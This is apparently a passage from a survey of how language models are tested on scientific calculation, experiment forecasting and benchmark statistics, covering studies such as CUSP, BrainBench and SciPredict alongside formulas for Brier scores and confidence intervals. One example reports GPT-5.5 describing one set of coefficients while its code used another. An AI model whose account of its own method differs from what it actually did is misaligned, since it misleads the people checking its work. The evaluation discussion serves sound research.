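Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.0%, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. The team classed 34.7% of the errors as rounding or precision problems, 33.4% as calculation errors, 13.4% as wrong formulas, 11.8% as wrong assumptions and 4.7% as wrong inputs.

These scores make the models look less accurate than they were, because an answer had to match every digit that the calculator displayed. One question asked what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. The correct answer was $53,892.27. Three models got it wrong, but all three were within about 0.03%, and DeepSeek was off by less than $2. If every rounding or precision error counted as correct, Grok 4 would score about 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 74%.

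Some of the published examples are also doubtful as questions. One asks for the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy, and its answer key comes from a rule of thumb. Another asks for the stress concentration factor of a metal composite, which depends on the shape of a hole or notch that the question doesn't mention. ChatGPT-5 replied that the information was insufficient, and the team recorded this as a refusal. Other mistakes were real and serious. In a lottery question, ChatGPT-5 put the number of ways to draw six balls from 76 at more than ten times the true figure.

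ORCA's error types may not match those of other studies. Herambourg and colleagues count a failure to convert Celsius to kelvin as a wrong assumption, but it would be a unit error under the definitions in TPS-CalcBench.

Newer models have replaced the five in the study. It concluded that language models can plan a calculation but not reliably carry it out, which is too broad a claim for the best of the newer models. In October 2026 Yang and Wang reported that Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra each solved all 52 of their standard mechanics problems, with tools switched off wherever the software allowed.

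### What tools change

When a model writes code and a computer runs it, the score mostly measures whether the model can choose a method and turn it into a correct program, rather than whether it can do arithmetic. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) says that tool use "relocates" the need for reasoning rather than removing it. The code may also run exactly as written and still give nonsense, as Spears found with his fusion simulation.

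In the SciDA study, running code raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on problems with redrawn numbers from 27.0% to 38.3%. Several 2026 studies found much smaller gains. On Ran's 436 atmospheric science problems, GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned on scored 97.6% when it wrote code and 95.6% when it worked in prose. Gull and colleagues offered Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini a code interpreter, and neither model's score changed by more than five points. Strong models had little room to improve on these tests, and both studies used textbook or exam-style problems. Code still helps with calculations that must be repeated until the answer converges. Models working in prose often stopped after one round or only wrote that more rounds were needed.

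Tools can also help diagnose errors. When Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a calculator, its overall score rose by 2.7 points, but its marks for choosing formulas did not change. A one-page formula sheet raised the score by 5.0 points. Missing formulas therefore lowered the model's score more than poor arithmetic did.

A tool can raise average accuracy while also introducing new errors. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang and Qomi, 2026) gave models a simulator for the chemistry of water and minerals. Average accuracy rose substantially, but the models also got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the simulator. On the medical calculations in *Medmarks* (2026), some models improved a great deal with a calculator or code, while others got worse. Some of the models that got worse ignored the tool, and some Qwen models changed a correct result the tool had given them.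 Evaluators should therefore report how many answers changed from wrong to right with the tool, and how many changed from right to wrong.

They should also report exactly which tools were available. *PRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of research physics, is a good example. It allowed code but not web search, ran every problem five times, and marked both final answers and intermediate results.

A tool helps little if a model calculates a physical limit but doesn't use it to reject an impossible problem. A second study, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026), tested models on questions about steel beams under loads that would make them collapse. Some questions asked for the bending moment left after unloading, which has no valid value for a collapsed beam. When asked separately to calculate the physical limits, the models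 had a typical error of 0.014% or less. Yet Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beams, although some loads were 30% above the collapse load. Access to Python made no detectable difference. In 22 of the 28 impossible beam and disk problems that Opus 5 accepted with Python, its code had printed a limit below the stated beam load or disk speed.

The form of the question explains some of this. The model had to give a single status, "solved" or "cannot solve", for four quantities, even though three were still valid. It rejected 14 of the 20 beams when it could give each quantity its own status, compared with 3 in a parallel run with a single status. This change did not help consistently on new problems. In a new set, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible cases and accepted all 40 possible ones when asked only whether the load or speed was possible. Newer models did better without such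 changes to the question, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol each rejected all 70 impossible cases they received. A calculation test should include some impossible problems, mixed with similar solvable ones to catch models that reject solvable problems too.

### What a reader catches and a program misses

A correct number can come from invalid reasoning. Suppose the gas question asked by what factor the pressure rises when the volume halves at constant temperature. A model that wrongly uses 25 for the temperature in both states still gets 2, because the temperature cancels. A program would mark the answer right, but a physicist reading the working would see that the model may get the next gas problem badly wrong.

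Asking for more than one quantity can expose such errors automatically. One of Yang and Wang's mechanics problems concerns a curved strip pushed until it snaps through. In an example they worked out, a common shortcut gives the critical force to within 0.3% but gets the bending moment at the clamp wrong by 68%, so a model that used the shortcut would pass a test that asked only for the force.

No such check catches an invalid argument for a correct conclusion. One hypersonic problem asked for a proof that, at very high speed, certain forces on a vehicle stop depending on how many times faster than sound it flies. GPT-5.2 reached that conclusion using a theory valid only at moderate supersonic speeds. The LLM judge, which had a reference solution, gave the answer 20 out of 100. A check of the conclusion alone would have passed the answer, even though the question had stated the conclusion.

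To measure how much automatic checks miss, Gull and colleagues had three experts mark every step in 300 responses. The program that checked final answers agreed with the experts' verdict 93% of the time. But in responses with correct answers, the automatic checks, including an LLM judge, found only 36% of the steps that the experts considered flawed. The team also planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers. The checks that relied on fixed calculations caught none, and each of four LLM judges caught at most about a third.

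Programs are better suited to tedious arithmetic. Gull's program recalculated the sums that models showed in their answers. It flagged at least one sum in 23% of the correct answers from Qwen3-235B, an older open model, and in 14% of those from Claude Sonnet 5. An expert reviewed 189 of the flags and found that 171 were real errors. The flag rates do not rank the two models fairly, because a model that shows more of its arithmetic gives the program more to flag.

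*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three small, older models, but that range shouldn't be applied to frontier models.

Reading the working also shows whether a model used the method it described. One of Ran's problems asked how smoke spreads on an overcast night and specified a set of coefficients. According to its explanation, GPT-5.5 used this set, but its code used a different one. The automatic checker could show only that the final number was wrong, whereas a reader could find the discrepancy by comparing the explanation with the code. An efficient approach is to have a program check every final number and displayed sum, and have experts read a sample of the working, as they would when checking an LLM judge.

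## Testing predictions of results the model cannot know

GPT-5 Pro predicted the unpublished outcome of a CAR-T experiment in which Derya Unutmaz had blocked the immune cells' sugar metabolism with 2-DG, a sugar look-alike. It predicted that the treated cells would kill about as well as untreated ones, or slightly worse, on the first day, and better over three days. Unutmaz calls the prediction "nearly perfect" in the November 2025 collection by Bubeck and colleagues, but he confirms only that killing improved and gives no measurements.

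Unutmaz doesn't say how many other unpublished results he asked about, or what a colleague would have guessed. The outcome was also less surprising than it sounds, because earlier in the session he had uploaded a figure showing that 2-DG lowered PD-1 and LAG-3, two receptors that restrain killer cells. Major cancer drugs work by blocking PD-1, so an immunologist who saw that figure might well have expected better killing too. GPT-5 Pro had also suggested using 2-DG this way before he asked for the prediction. Still, killer cells rely on sugar metabolism to attack quickly, so the treatment could have harmed them. The model's answer addressed this risk and predicted that the cells would have recovered, because the exposure ended two weeks before the test.

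Unutmaz's summary also counts the fall in PD-1 and LAG-3 among the model's correct predictions, although he had already given the model the data. GPT-5 Pro correctly predicted the effect of adding the sugar mannose along with 2-DG, but he warns that it may have drawn on his lab's own preprint.

### Scoring a forecast

To show that a model can predict results, an evaluator needs outcomes that the model can't know, questions and marking rules fixed before anyone sees its answers, and a simple baseline to compare it with. The CAR-T case clearly meets only the first condition. A lab could meet all three by drawing 30 unpublished experiments at random from its records, including those that found no effect. Someone who doesn't know the results would write the prompts, and the model would give a probability for each outcome.

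The Brier score is a common way to mark such probabilities. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

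Suppose a lab runs ten experiments to test whether a treatment improves killing, and the treatment works in seven. The table compares four ways of forecasting the results.

| Forecast that the treatment will work | Correct calls | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | No call made | 0.250 |
| 70% every time | 7 of 10 | 0.210 |
| 90% every time | 7 of 10 | 0.250 |
| 80% for seven experiments (six worked), 30% for three (one worked) | 8 of 10 | 0.155 |

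Someone who says 90% every time makes as many correct calls as someone who says 70%, but scores no better than someone who always says 50%, because the three misses add so much squared error. The last forecaster tells the experiments apart to some extent, and makes 26% less squared error than the baseline, the constant 70% forecast (1 − 0.155/0.210). For a fair comparison, the evaluator should take the 70% from earlier experiments, since nobody could know the success rate of these ten in advance.

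### Keeping the answer away from the model

Waiting for new results is slow, so most evaluators run backtests, in which they ask about past events as if they had not happened yet. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes how contamination from training data or search can spoil a backtest.

The usual defence against leaks from training data is to ask only about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. A journal's publication date isn't enough to show that a result came after the cutoff, because a preprint may have appeared months earlier. Questions also go out of date as newer models arrive. OpenAI gives 20 April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Sol, so the model may already have seen the results in a benchmark built from papers published in 2025.

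Evaluators can estimate how much a backtest overstates a model's forecasting ability by comparing the model's errors on events before and after its cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that the raw difference can mislead because the earlier events may have been easier to predict, and because a model's legitimate knowledge varies with an event's distance from the cutoff. The paper adjusts for difficulty, for example by using forecasts that people made at the time.

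Search is harder to control because date filters can let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that about a third of the pages Google and DuckDuckGo returned with date filters on contained information from after the chosen date. A page may keep its original date after an update, or carry a sidebar of current news. To prevent this, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines a date filter, a language model that checks the results for leaks, date limits on other tools, and a block on the sites that will be used to settle the question.

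Even a good filter misses some leaks. An audit in *OracleProto* (2026) found that 137 of 10,000 filtered search results (1.37%) still stated a fact from after the cutoff. If an agent reads 50 such results and leaks are independent, it has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak (1 − 0.9863⁵⁰). Many leaked facts will be irrelevant to the question, so the chance of finding the answer is much lower.

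Unpublished results avoid both problems, as long as the prompt doesn't reveal the outcome. Questions about future events, such as the highest temperature at which any material will superconduct by the end of 2027, also avoid them, but the evaluator has to wait for the answer.

### CUSP and its yes-or-no questions

CUSP, a test suite from May 2026, is designed to measure scientific forecasting. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built it from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. Most came from abstracts in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the rest from prominent AI papers and leaderboards. They used GPT-4o to turn the events into questions and Grok-3, a model from another company, to remove those it rated as faulty. The remaining 17,429 questions ask whether an advance will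 happen by a given date, which of four approaches will achieve it, when it will appear, or how the model would go about it.

Wu, Lu and colleagues tested six models. On events after its August 2025 cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time, while always answering no would have scored 57.0% across the full set. On average, it predicted advances 9.5 months later than they happened. They conclude that models reason well about existing science but have limited ability to predict what comes next.

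The comparison with always answering no is weaker than it looks, because that strategy gains from the test having more false statements than true ones, which a model had no way of knowing. The true statements described events that had happened, and the team made the false ones by having GPT-4o alter true statements. Altered statements made up 3,656 of the 6,411 yes-or-no questions, so always answering no scores 57.0%. If true and altered statements count equally, always answering no scores 50%, and GPT-5.4 does only slightly better, with 51.6% on the full set.

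More seriously, these questions may not measure forecasting at all. GPT-5.4 scored 50.3% on events from before its cutoff, only 1.2 points more than on later ones, perhaps because it didn't remember the individual papers. On a sample of 500 events, the team let it search the web without any date limit, so that it could look up what had happened. Its score for picking the right approach rose to 95.6%, which suggests that it usually found the paper, but it reached only 59.9% on the yes-or-no questions.

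Nearly all the remaining errors were on altered statements. For events after the cutoff, GPT-5.4 with open search had an almost perfect Brier score of 0.016 on the true statements. On the altered statements it scored 0.518, about twice as bad as assigning a 50% probability every time.

Two published examples suggest why. In one, the true statement was that a thin film would block about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference at a thickness of one micrometre, and the altered version changed 70 to 75. A physicist might predict better shielding films, but could hardly predict a difference of five decibels. The other example comes from a paper on metal catalysts, which found that interactions between metal atoms dominate the effects of the material underneath. The altered version added "for particle sizes below 2 nm". GPT-5.4 found the paper and answered yes, and the team marked this wrong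 because the abstract doesn't mention that limit. But according to the abstract, the theory covers both nanoparticles and single atoms, so the altered statement may well be true.

Altered statements only had to no longer be directly supported by the source abstract. But the question is whether *any* method will achieve something by a certain date, and one abstract can't show that none did. A sensible forecaster would also give a low probability to almost any finding described in such detail. GPT-5.4 did this when asked about a specific result on opioid drugs, reasoning that such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by December 2025. The answer counted as an error because the finding had appeared.

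Some of the errors were real. For example, GPT-5.4 was asked whether any AI system would score 90% on a coding benchmark by June 2025. It found scores of about 85% and answered yes because it expected further progress, although it could have checked whether any system had reached 90% by that date.

The strongest evidence in favour of the yes-or-no questions is a small human study. On 100 events in AI research, people scored 73.0% and GPT-4o scored 52.5% with the same background material, so the questions can't be pure noise, at least in that field. But the participants answered after many of the events had happened. The team told them to skip any they recognized, but they may still have vaguely remembered others. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, with a cutoff of October 2023.

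At least part of the lateness has a simpler explanation, which is that CUSP includes only events that had happened by March 2026. For an event after August 2025, GPT-5.4 could guess at most a few months too early without naming a date before its own cutoff, but it could guess any number of years too late. An advance that it expected in early 2026 but that still hasn't happened would not be in the data. To test for a real bias towards late dates, the team would need to list possible advances beforehand and include those that never happened.

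Wu, Lu and colleagues also report that always guessing the average date of the events beat every model. Nobody could have known that average in advance, and it was very hard to beat for GPT-5.4 because the events used to test that model all fell within about seven months. A fairer baseline would be a fixed delay after the cutoff. Llama 3.3, one of the weaker models on the other questions, had the best date score of the six, apparently because many of its guesses were close to mid-2025, near the middle of the period.

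The 79.2% is the most trustworthy of the main results, since open search shows that the answer key is mostly sound. It measures how well GPT-5.4 recognizes a good approach among four. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own approach, an LLM judge gave it only 3.3 out of 10 for matching the method researchers had used. That score is rough, because the judge's overall scores correlated only weakly with human ones (0.34), and a sound proposal can differ from the method that succeeded.

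### BrainBench

An earlier study seems to contradict CUSP. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, which pairs real abstracts from a 2023 neuroscience journal with altered copies. In each copy, an expert changed the main result, for example by turning a decrease into an increase, but left the background and methods alone. Models chose the real abstract in 81.4% of 200 pairs on average. The study also tested 171 neuroscientists, who averaged 63.4%. Those who rated their expertise highest for a given question averaged 66.2%.

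The team didn't ask the models which abstract was real. They measured the perplexity of each version, which is how surprising the text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Each term in the sum is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a word fragment given the fragments before it, and t is the number of fragments. If a model typically assigns the next fragment a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

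The models might have memorized the test abstracts, so Luo and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have been in their training data, than on later ones. The team also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test abstracts, and it still beat the experts. When models were given only the altered sentences, their accuracy fell sharply, so they were using the background and methods and not just detecting awkward edits.

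Even so, choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than predicting an experiment. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and may choose background that leads up to it. A model can use that background as a hint without working out what the experiment would show. A stricter test would give the model only the methods, written by someone who hasn't seen the outcome.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In BrainBench, a model compares two versions of a result, one of which is real. In CUSP's yes-or-no questions, a model must judge whether anyone will achieve a stated result by a certain date, which also depends on funding, luck and other labs' work. BrainBench's alterations usually change the meaning of the result, while some of CUSP's only change a number. GPT-5.4 did well on CUSP's multiple-choice questions. Together, the studies support the claim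 that models can often pick out the real result or method from a short list, but neither shows that models can reliably predict what will happen without such a list.

### Predicting experiments with newer models

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to those a working scientist would ask. Specialists took 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025, described the set-up and the measurements, and asked models to predict the outcome. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required a number or a written answer. The 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 14% and 26%. A separate group of human experts scored about 20%.

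The best models therefore did slightly better than the experts on average, but the experts were much better at judging when their predictions were likely to be right. Both the experts and the models rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their ratings. A lab that wanted to skip experiments with predictable results could make some use of the experts' ratings, but not of the models' ratings.

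Luo and colleagues had found the opposite on BrainBench, where models were more often right when they were more confident. They measured confidence by the difference in perplexity between the two abstracts, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence. Perplexity may contain useful information about a model's uncertainty that its self-ratings don't reflect, but the tasks also differ too much to be sure.

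A forecasting test is more informative if it also checks whether the model can answer the same question once the evidence exists. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *RAP*, did this for trends in AI research. They gave agents a searchable archive of 356,357 dated papers and asked whether a line of research would gain or lose share within its field over the next six months. After the six months had passed, they asked about the same change again and let the agents search the new papers. GPT-6 Sol was right 72.6% of the time looking back and 52.7% looking ahead, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike with CUSP, faulty questions can't explain most of the low forecasting score, because the questions were clearly answerable.

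GPT-6 Sol failed to forecast these changes even though nearly all of them happened before its cutoff, so leaked knowledge could only have helped. The team also shuffled each model's probabilities among the five dates on which it had answered a question. The shuffled forecasts had a better Brier score than the originals in seven of eight comparisons, so the changes in the models' probabilities didn't follow the real changes. The trends may be very hard to predict, and without a human score we can't tell how much better a specialist would do.

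Models did much better at predicting experiments in machine learning. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested them on outcomes that didn't exist until the team ran the experiments. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds or predicting taxi fares, and the team ran each one. Five models then saw the program, its current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. In October 2026 the team reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It got the direction of the change right 82% of the time, and its predictions shared about half of their variation with the real outcomes (R² = 0.49).

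The team estimates that choosing the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would bring about 70% of the gain from the best idea available (√0.49 = 0.70), with both gains measured from the average idea. R² measures how closely the predictions follow a straight line, so it doesn't penalize predictions that are consistently too small. The models' predictions were too small. When a change had a large effect, Opus 5.5 predicted only about 60% of it.

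The 82% should be compared with the share of ideas that worked as intended, rather than with 50%. The team had asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it, so a model could often get the direction right just by recognizing what an idea was meant to do. The results were new, but the eight tasks came from old public competitions, and the models may have read about what had worked in them.

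Opus 5.5's predictions were also much better for some tasks than for others. Its R² was 0.94 for a program that detects abusive comments and 0.39 for the one that identifies dog breeds. A lab that wants to use a model to choose experiments should therefore first test it on the lab's own unpublished results.

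## Working out how much a few cases or a score can support

Suppose a lab asks a model to predict three of its unpublished experiments, each of which could come out better, worse or unchanged, and the model gets all three right. A model that guessed at random would do the same one time in 27, or nearly 4% of the time, which limits how strongly the result supports the lab's conclusion that the model can usually predict such experiments. Much the same arithmetic applies to a benchmark score.

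### Three successes and sixty clean checks

A confidence interval is the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. Statisticians usually calculate a 95% interval, which comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The exact version, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, leaves out any rate that would produce a result at least as high as the actual one less than 2.5% of the time, and does the same for low results. When a model succeeds in all n of its cases, the interval runs up to 100%, and its lower end is the rate for which

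(lowest rate)ⁿ = 0.025

For three successes in three tries, the lower end of the range is 29%, because 0.292³ ≈ 0.025. The model may succeed almost always or fail more than two times in three. Six successes in a row raise the lower end to 54%, and no shorter unbroken run supports the claim "more than half the time". Supporting "more than nine times in ten" takes 36 successes in a row. Three failures in three tries are equally weak evidence, since the model's success rate may still be as high as 71%.

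The same reasoning applies to a search for errors. Suppose a scientist checks 60 references in a model's report and finds nothing wrong. If the model got 5% of its references wrong, all 60 would still be correct 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰), so the scientist can't rule out an error rate of about 5%. In general, if n checks find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is a one-sided 95% limit, used because the scientist is worried only about a rate that is too high. A two-sided 95% interval would reach 6%. To bring the one-sided limit down to 1%, the scientist would have to check about 300 references without finding an error.

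### Cases chosen by hand

These calculations assume that the evaluator drew the cases independently and at random from the class of problems the claim is about. Suppose a field has 100 typical problems and a model can solve 20 of them. If an expert draws three at random, the model will solve all three less than 1% of the time. An expert who instead picks three that look suited to a language model could easily see three successes, and would then calculate an interval of 29% to 100% for a model whose true rate is 20%.

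Experts can't reliably fix this by choosing a mix of easy and hard problems. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. According to NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, the difficulty ratings that question writers gave GPQA Diamond questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

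A better method is to list the problems first and let a random number generator choose which to use. If an expert lists 40 problems and draws ten this way, the interval calculated from those ten applies to the whole list, and readers can judge whether the list represents the field.

### How many tries

If a model solves a task 5% of the time, 30 tries have a 79% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95³⁰). The chance is the same if 30 people try once each and only those who succeed post the result. A reported success therefore means little without the number of tries. One success in a single try is consistent with any true rate from 2.5% to 100%, while one success in 30 tries is consistent only with rates from about 0.1% to 17%. Feng and colleagues stated how many Erdős problems their agent had attempted, which readers need to know to interpret its successes.

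The usual way to report repeated tries is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all the tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by making n attempts at each task, counting the number c that succeed, and averaging

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all failures. If a model succeeds in two of ten attempts, its pass@1 on that task is 20% and its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the 20% into 1 − 0.8⁵ gives only 67%, and Chen and colleagues show that this simpler estimate is biased.

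The Codex model solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. The higher figure assumes that someone can pick out a program that works. An improved version, Codex-S, wrote at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems in 100 attempts. When the program was instead chosen by the highest average probability the model gave it, only 44.5% of the problems were solved, not much better than the 37.7% for a single attempt. A mathematician who can check every proof gets most of the benefit of repeated attempts, but a biologist who needs a month in the laboratory to test each suggestion gets much less and should look at the single-attempt score, pass@1.

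### The margin on a benchmark score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger pool of similar questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the model's score on the benchmark and the score it would get on the whole pool. For questions marked right or wrong, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. For a score of 92% on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond,

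1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 198) ≈ 0.038

so the margin is about 3.8 percentage points either way, and the interval runs from 88.2% to 95.8%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions. labindex, a website that tracks benchmarks, lists top scores of 94.1% and 93.5% on GPQA Diamond for June 2026. Those scores are about one question apart, so they are no reason to prefer either model.

Someone who cares only about these 198 questions can use a narrower interval, because the choice of questions no longer adds error. Keller and colleagues call performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider pool of questions "generalized accuracy". Two models may clearly differ in benchmark accuracy even with only weak evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy. Most claims about scientific ability are about generalized accuracy.

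Miller's formula relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, show that the formula can fail badly on small sets. If a model gets every question right, p(1 − p) is zero, so the margin is also zero. At other high scores, the interval can extend past 100%. Both faults appeared when they applied the formula to real results from a 20-question test. In simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often on smaller sets.

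Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The exact interval is also safe, but it is usually wider than it needs to be.

| Result | Usual formula | Exact | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 29% to 100% | 44% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 55% to 99.7% | 60% to 98% |
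| 182 of 198 | 88% to 96% | 87% to 95% | 87% to 95% |

The choice of formula matters a great deal for a set of ten questions but hardly at all for a set of 198. Standard software calculates all three formulas, so there is little reason to use the usual one on a small set.

### Two models on the same questions

Suppose model A gets 182 of the 198 questions right and model B gets 172, a difference of 5.1 points. If an evaluator has only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), and the 95% interval runs from −1.0 to 11.1 points, so B could be the better model.

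An evaluator who can see the individual answers can do better. Suppose that both models answer the same 170 questions correctly and both miss the same 14. Those questions can't help to separate the models. Of the other 14, A gets 12 right and B gets two. A paired comparison gives each question a difference of 1, 0 or −1 and calculates the standard error from those differences:

SE = √(((12 + 2)/198 − (10/198)²) / 198) ≈ 0.0186

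The interval is now 1.4 to 8.7 points, so A is probably better. A simple check supports this, because if the models were equally good, the 14 questions would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2 only about 1.3% of the time.

Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. The gain, which Miller calls "free", is available only if evaluators publish results for each question, and many leaderboards give only totals.

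Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates the smallest difference between two models that can be established with the 164 programming problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex. If the models solve about half the problems, comparing single answers without pairing the results by problem can establish only differences of at least 11 percentage points. Either pairing the results or averaging many answers to each problem lowers that minimum to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

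Comparing many models raises the problem of selection again. With 22 models there are 231 pairs. Even if all the models were equally good, about 12 pairs would, on average, show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. Evaluators should decide in advance which comparisons matter, or set a stricter standard for the rest.

### Repeated answers and related questions

Asking every question several times reduces the part of the error that comes from a model's inconsistency. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a developer's account of its own testing, describes a procedure that collects five answers to each of the 198 questions, or 990 in all. For a score of 92%, using n = 990 in the formula would give a margin of 1.7 points, which is too small because the benchmark still has only 198 questions. Miller's solution is to average the five scores for each question, then calculate the standard error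 from the 198 averages.

How much repetition helps depends on the questions. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, collecting five answers to each reduces the margin of error by about a third, and even an unlimited number would reduce it by only 42%. Repetition helps more when two models answer the same questions, since much of the variation between questions cancels out. Under similar assumptions, Miller calculates that the smallest true difference a 198-question test would detect 80% of the time falls from about 13 points with one answer per question to about 7.5 points with ten. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take roughly 1,000 questions, even with no variation between repeated answers to the same question.

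Many benchmarks also contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage or several versions of one problem with different numbers. A model that fails one version will probably fail the others, so each extra version adds little information. If every group has m questions, the margin grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how similar the results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

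Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on school arithmetic problems generated from templates. Results on different versions of the same template were strongly correlated (ρ ≈ 0.74). With ten versions of each of ten templates, this correlation makes the standard error √(1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 2.8 times as large as it would be for 100 independent problems, so the set is worth only about 13 independent problems. Ordinary 95% intervals, which assume the problems are independent, contained the true score only 51% of the time for such sets.

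Related questions don't always matter this much. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was typically only about 0.04. Qiu found that 40 tasks from two of the projects gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random from the whole set. Evaluators can estimate ρ from earlier models' results on the same benchmark. A test with only a few groups has too little information to estimate it well.

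The formula also applies to case studies. If an expert asks ten questions about one paper, and the answers are as closely related as those to Qiu's arithmetic problems, the ten answers provide little more evidence than one independent case.

### Errors that no interval includes

All these intervals describe the error from having a limited number of questions or answers, and they can't correct for a test that measures the wrong thing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.5% on Ran and colleagues' audited multiple-choice problems, with a margin of only about 1.6 points, but it scored 18 points lower when it had to calculate the answers without seeing the options. Using ten times as many multiple-choice questions would have narrowed the margin without making the score less misleading.

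Intervals also leave out the effect of wording. Jo and Wilson point out that benchmark makers usually word each question only one way, so the variation between questions can't show how much the score would change if someone rephrased them all.

Faulty questions can also shift a score by more than its margin. labindex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions in GPQA Diamond may be invalid. If a model scored 92% and the invalid questions were the 8% it got wrong, it would have answered every valid question correctly, even though the interval around its score only reaches 95.8%.

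### When one success is enough

Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators need large samples to measure an agent's average performance, but not to find out what it can do at its best. This is a good defense of the small samples in studies that examine a few cases closely.

How convincing one success is depends on how likely it would have been without the ability being tested. A model that knows the subject is at most four times as likely to answer a four-option question correctly as one that is guessing, so one correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. A model has practically no chance of producing a valid proof of an open problem by guessing, so a single proof is overwhelming evidence that the model can produce one, provided that the proof is correct and nobody supplied the key idea. Wang agrees that nobody would object to a sample of one in such a case.

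Wang also notes that a model will probably fail any problem hard enough to make one success decisive, and an expected failure provides almost no information. Once models solve some of a set of hard problems, comparing their scores requires the same statistics as any other test. Wang suggests getting more information from each problem, as interviewers do when they follow how a candidate reached an answer, instead of reducing hours of work to right or wrong. Expert case studies already follow a model's work in this way.

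The defence of small samples therefore works for existence claims, but not for rate claims.

### Matching claims to evidence

The numbers of cases in this table assume independent random draws from the class of tasks named in the claim.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this at least once | One verified success that guessing could not explain | Number of tries, prompts and any human help |
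| It succeeds more than half the time | At least six successes in a row, or a larger sample with some failures | Exact or Wilson interval, and how the evaluator chose the cases |
| It makes a certain error less than 5% of the time | About 60 checks without an error (about 300 for less than 1%) | Number of checks and who made them |
| It will succeed if given several tries | pass@k, and a practical way to recognize a correct answer | pass@1, k and the cost of checking |
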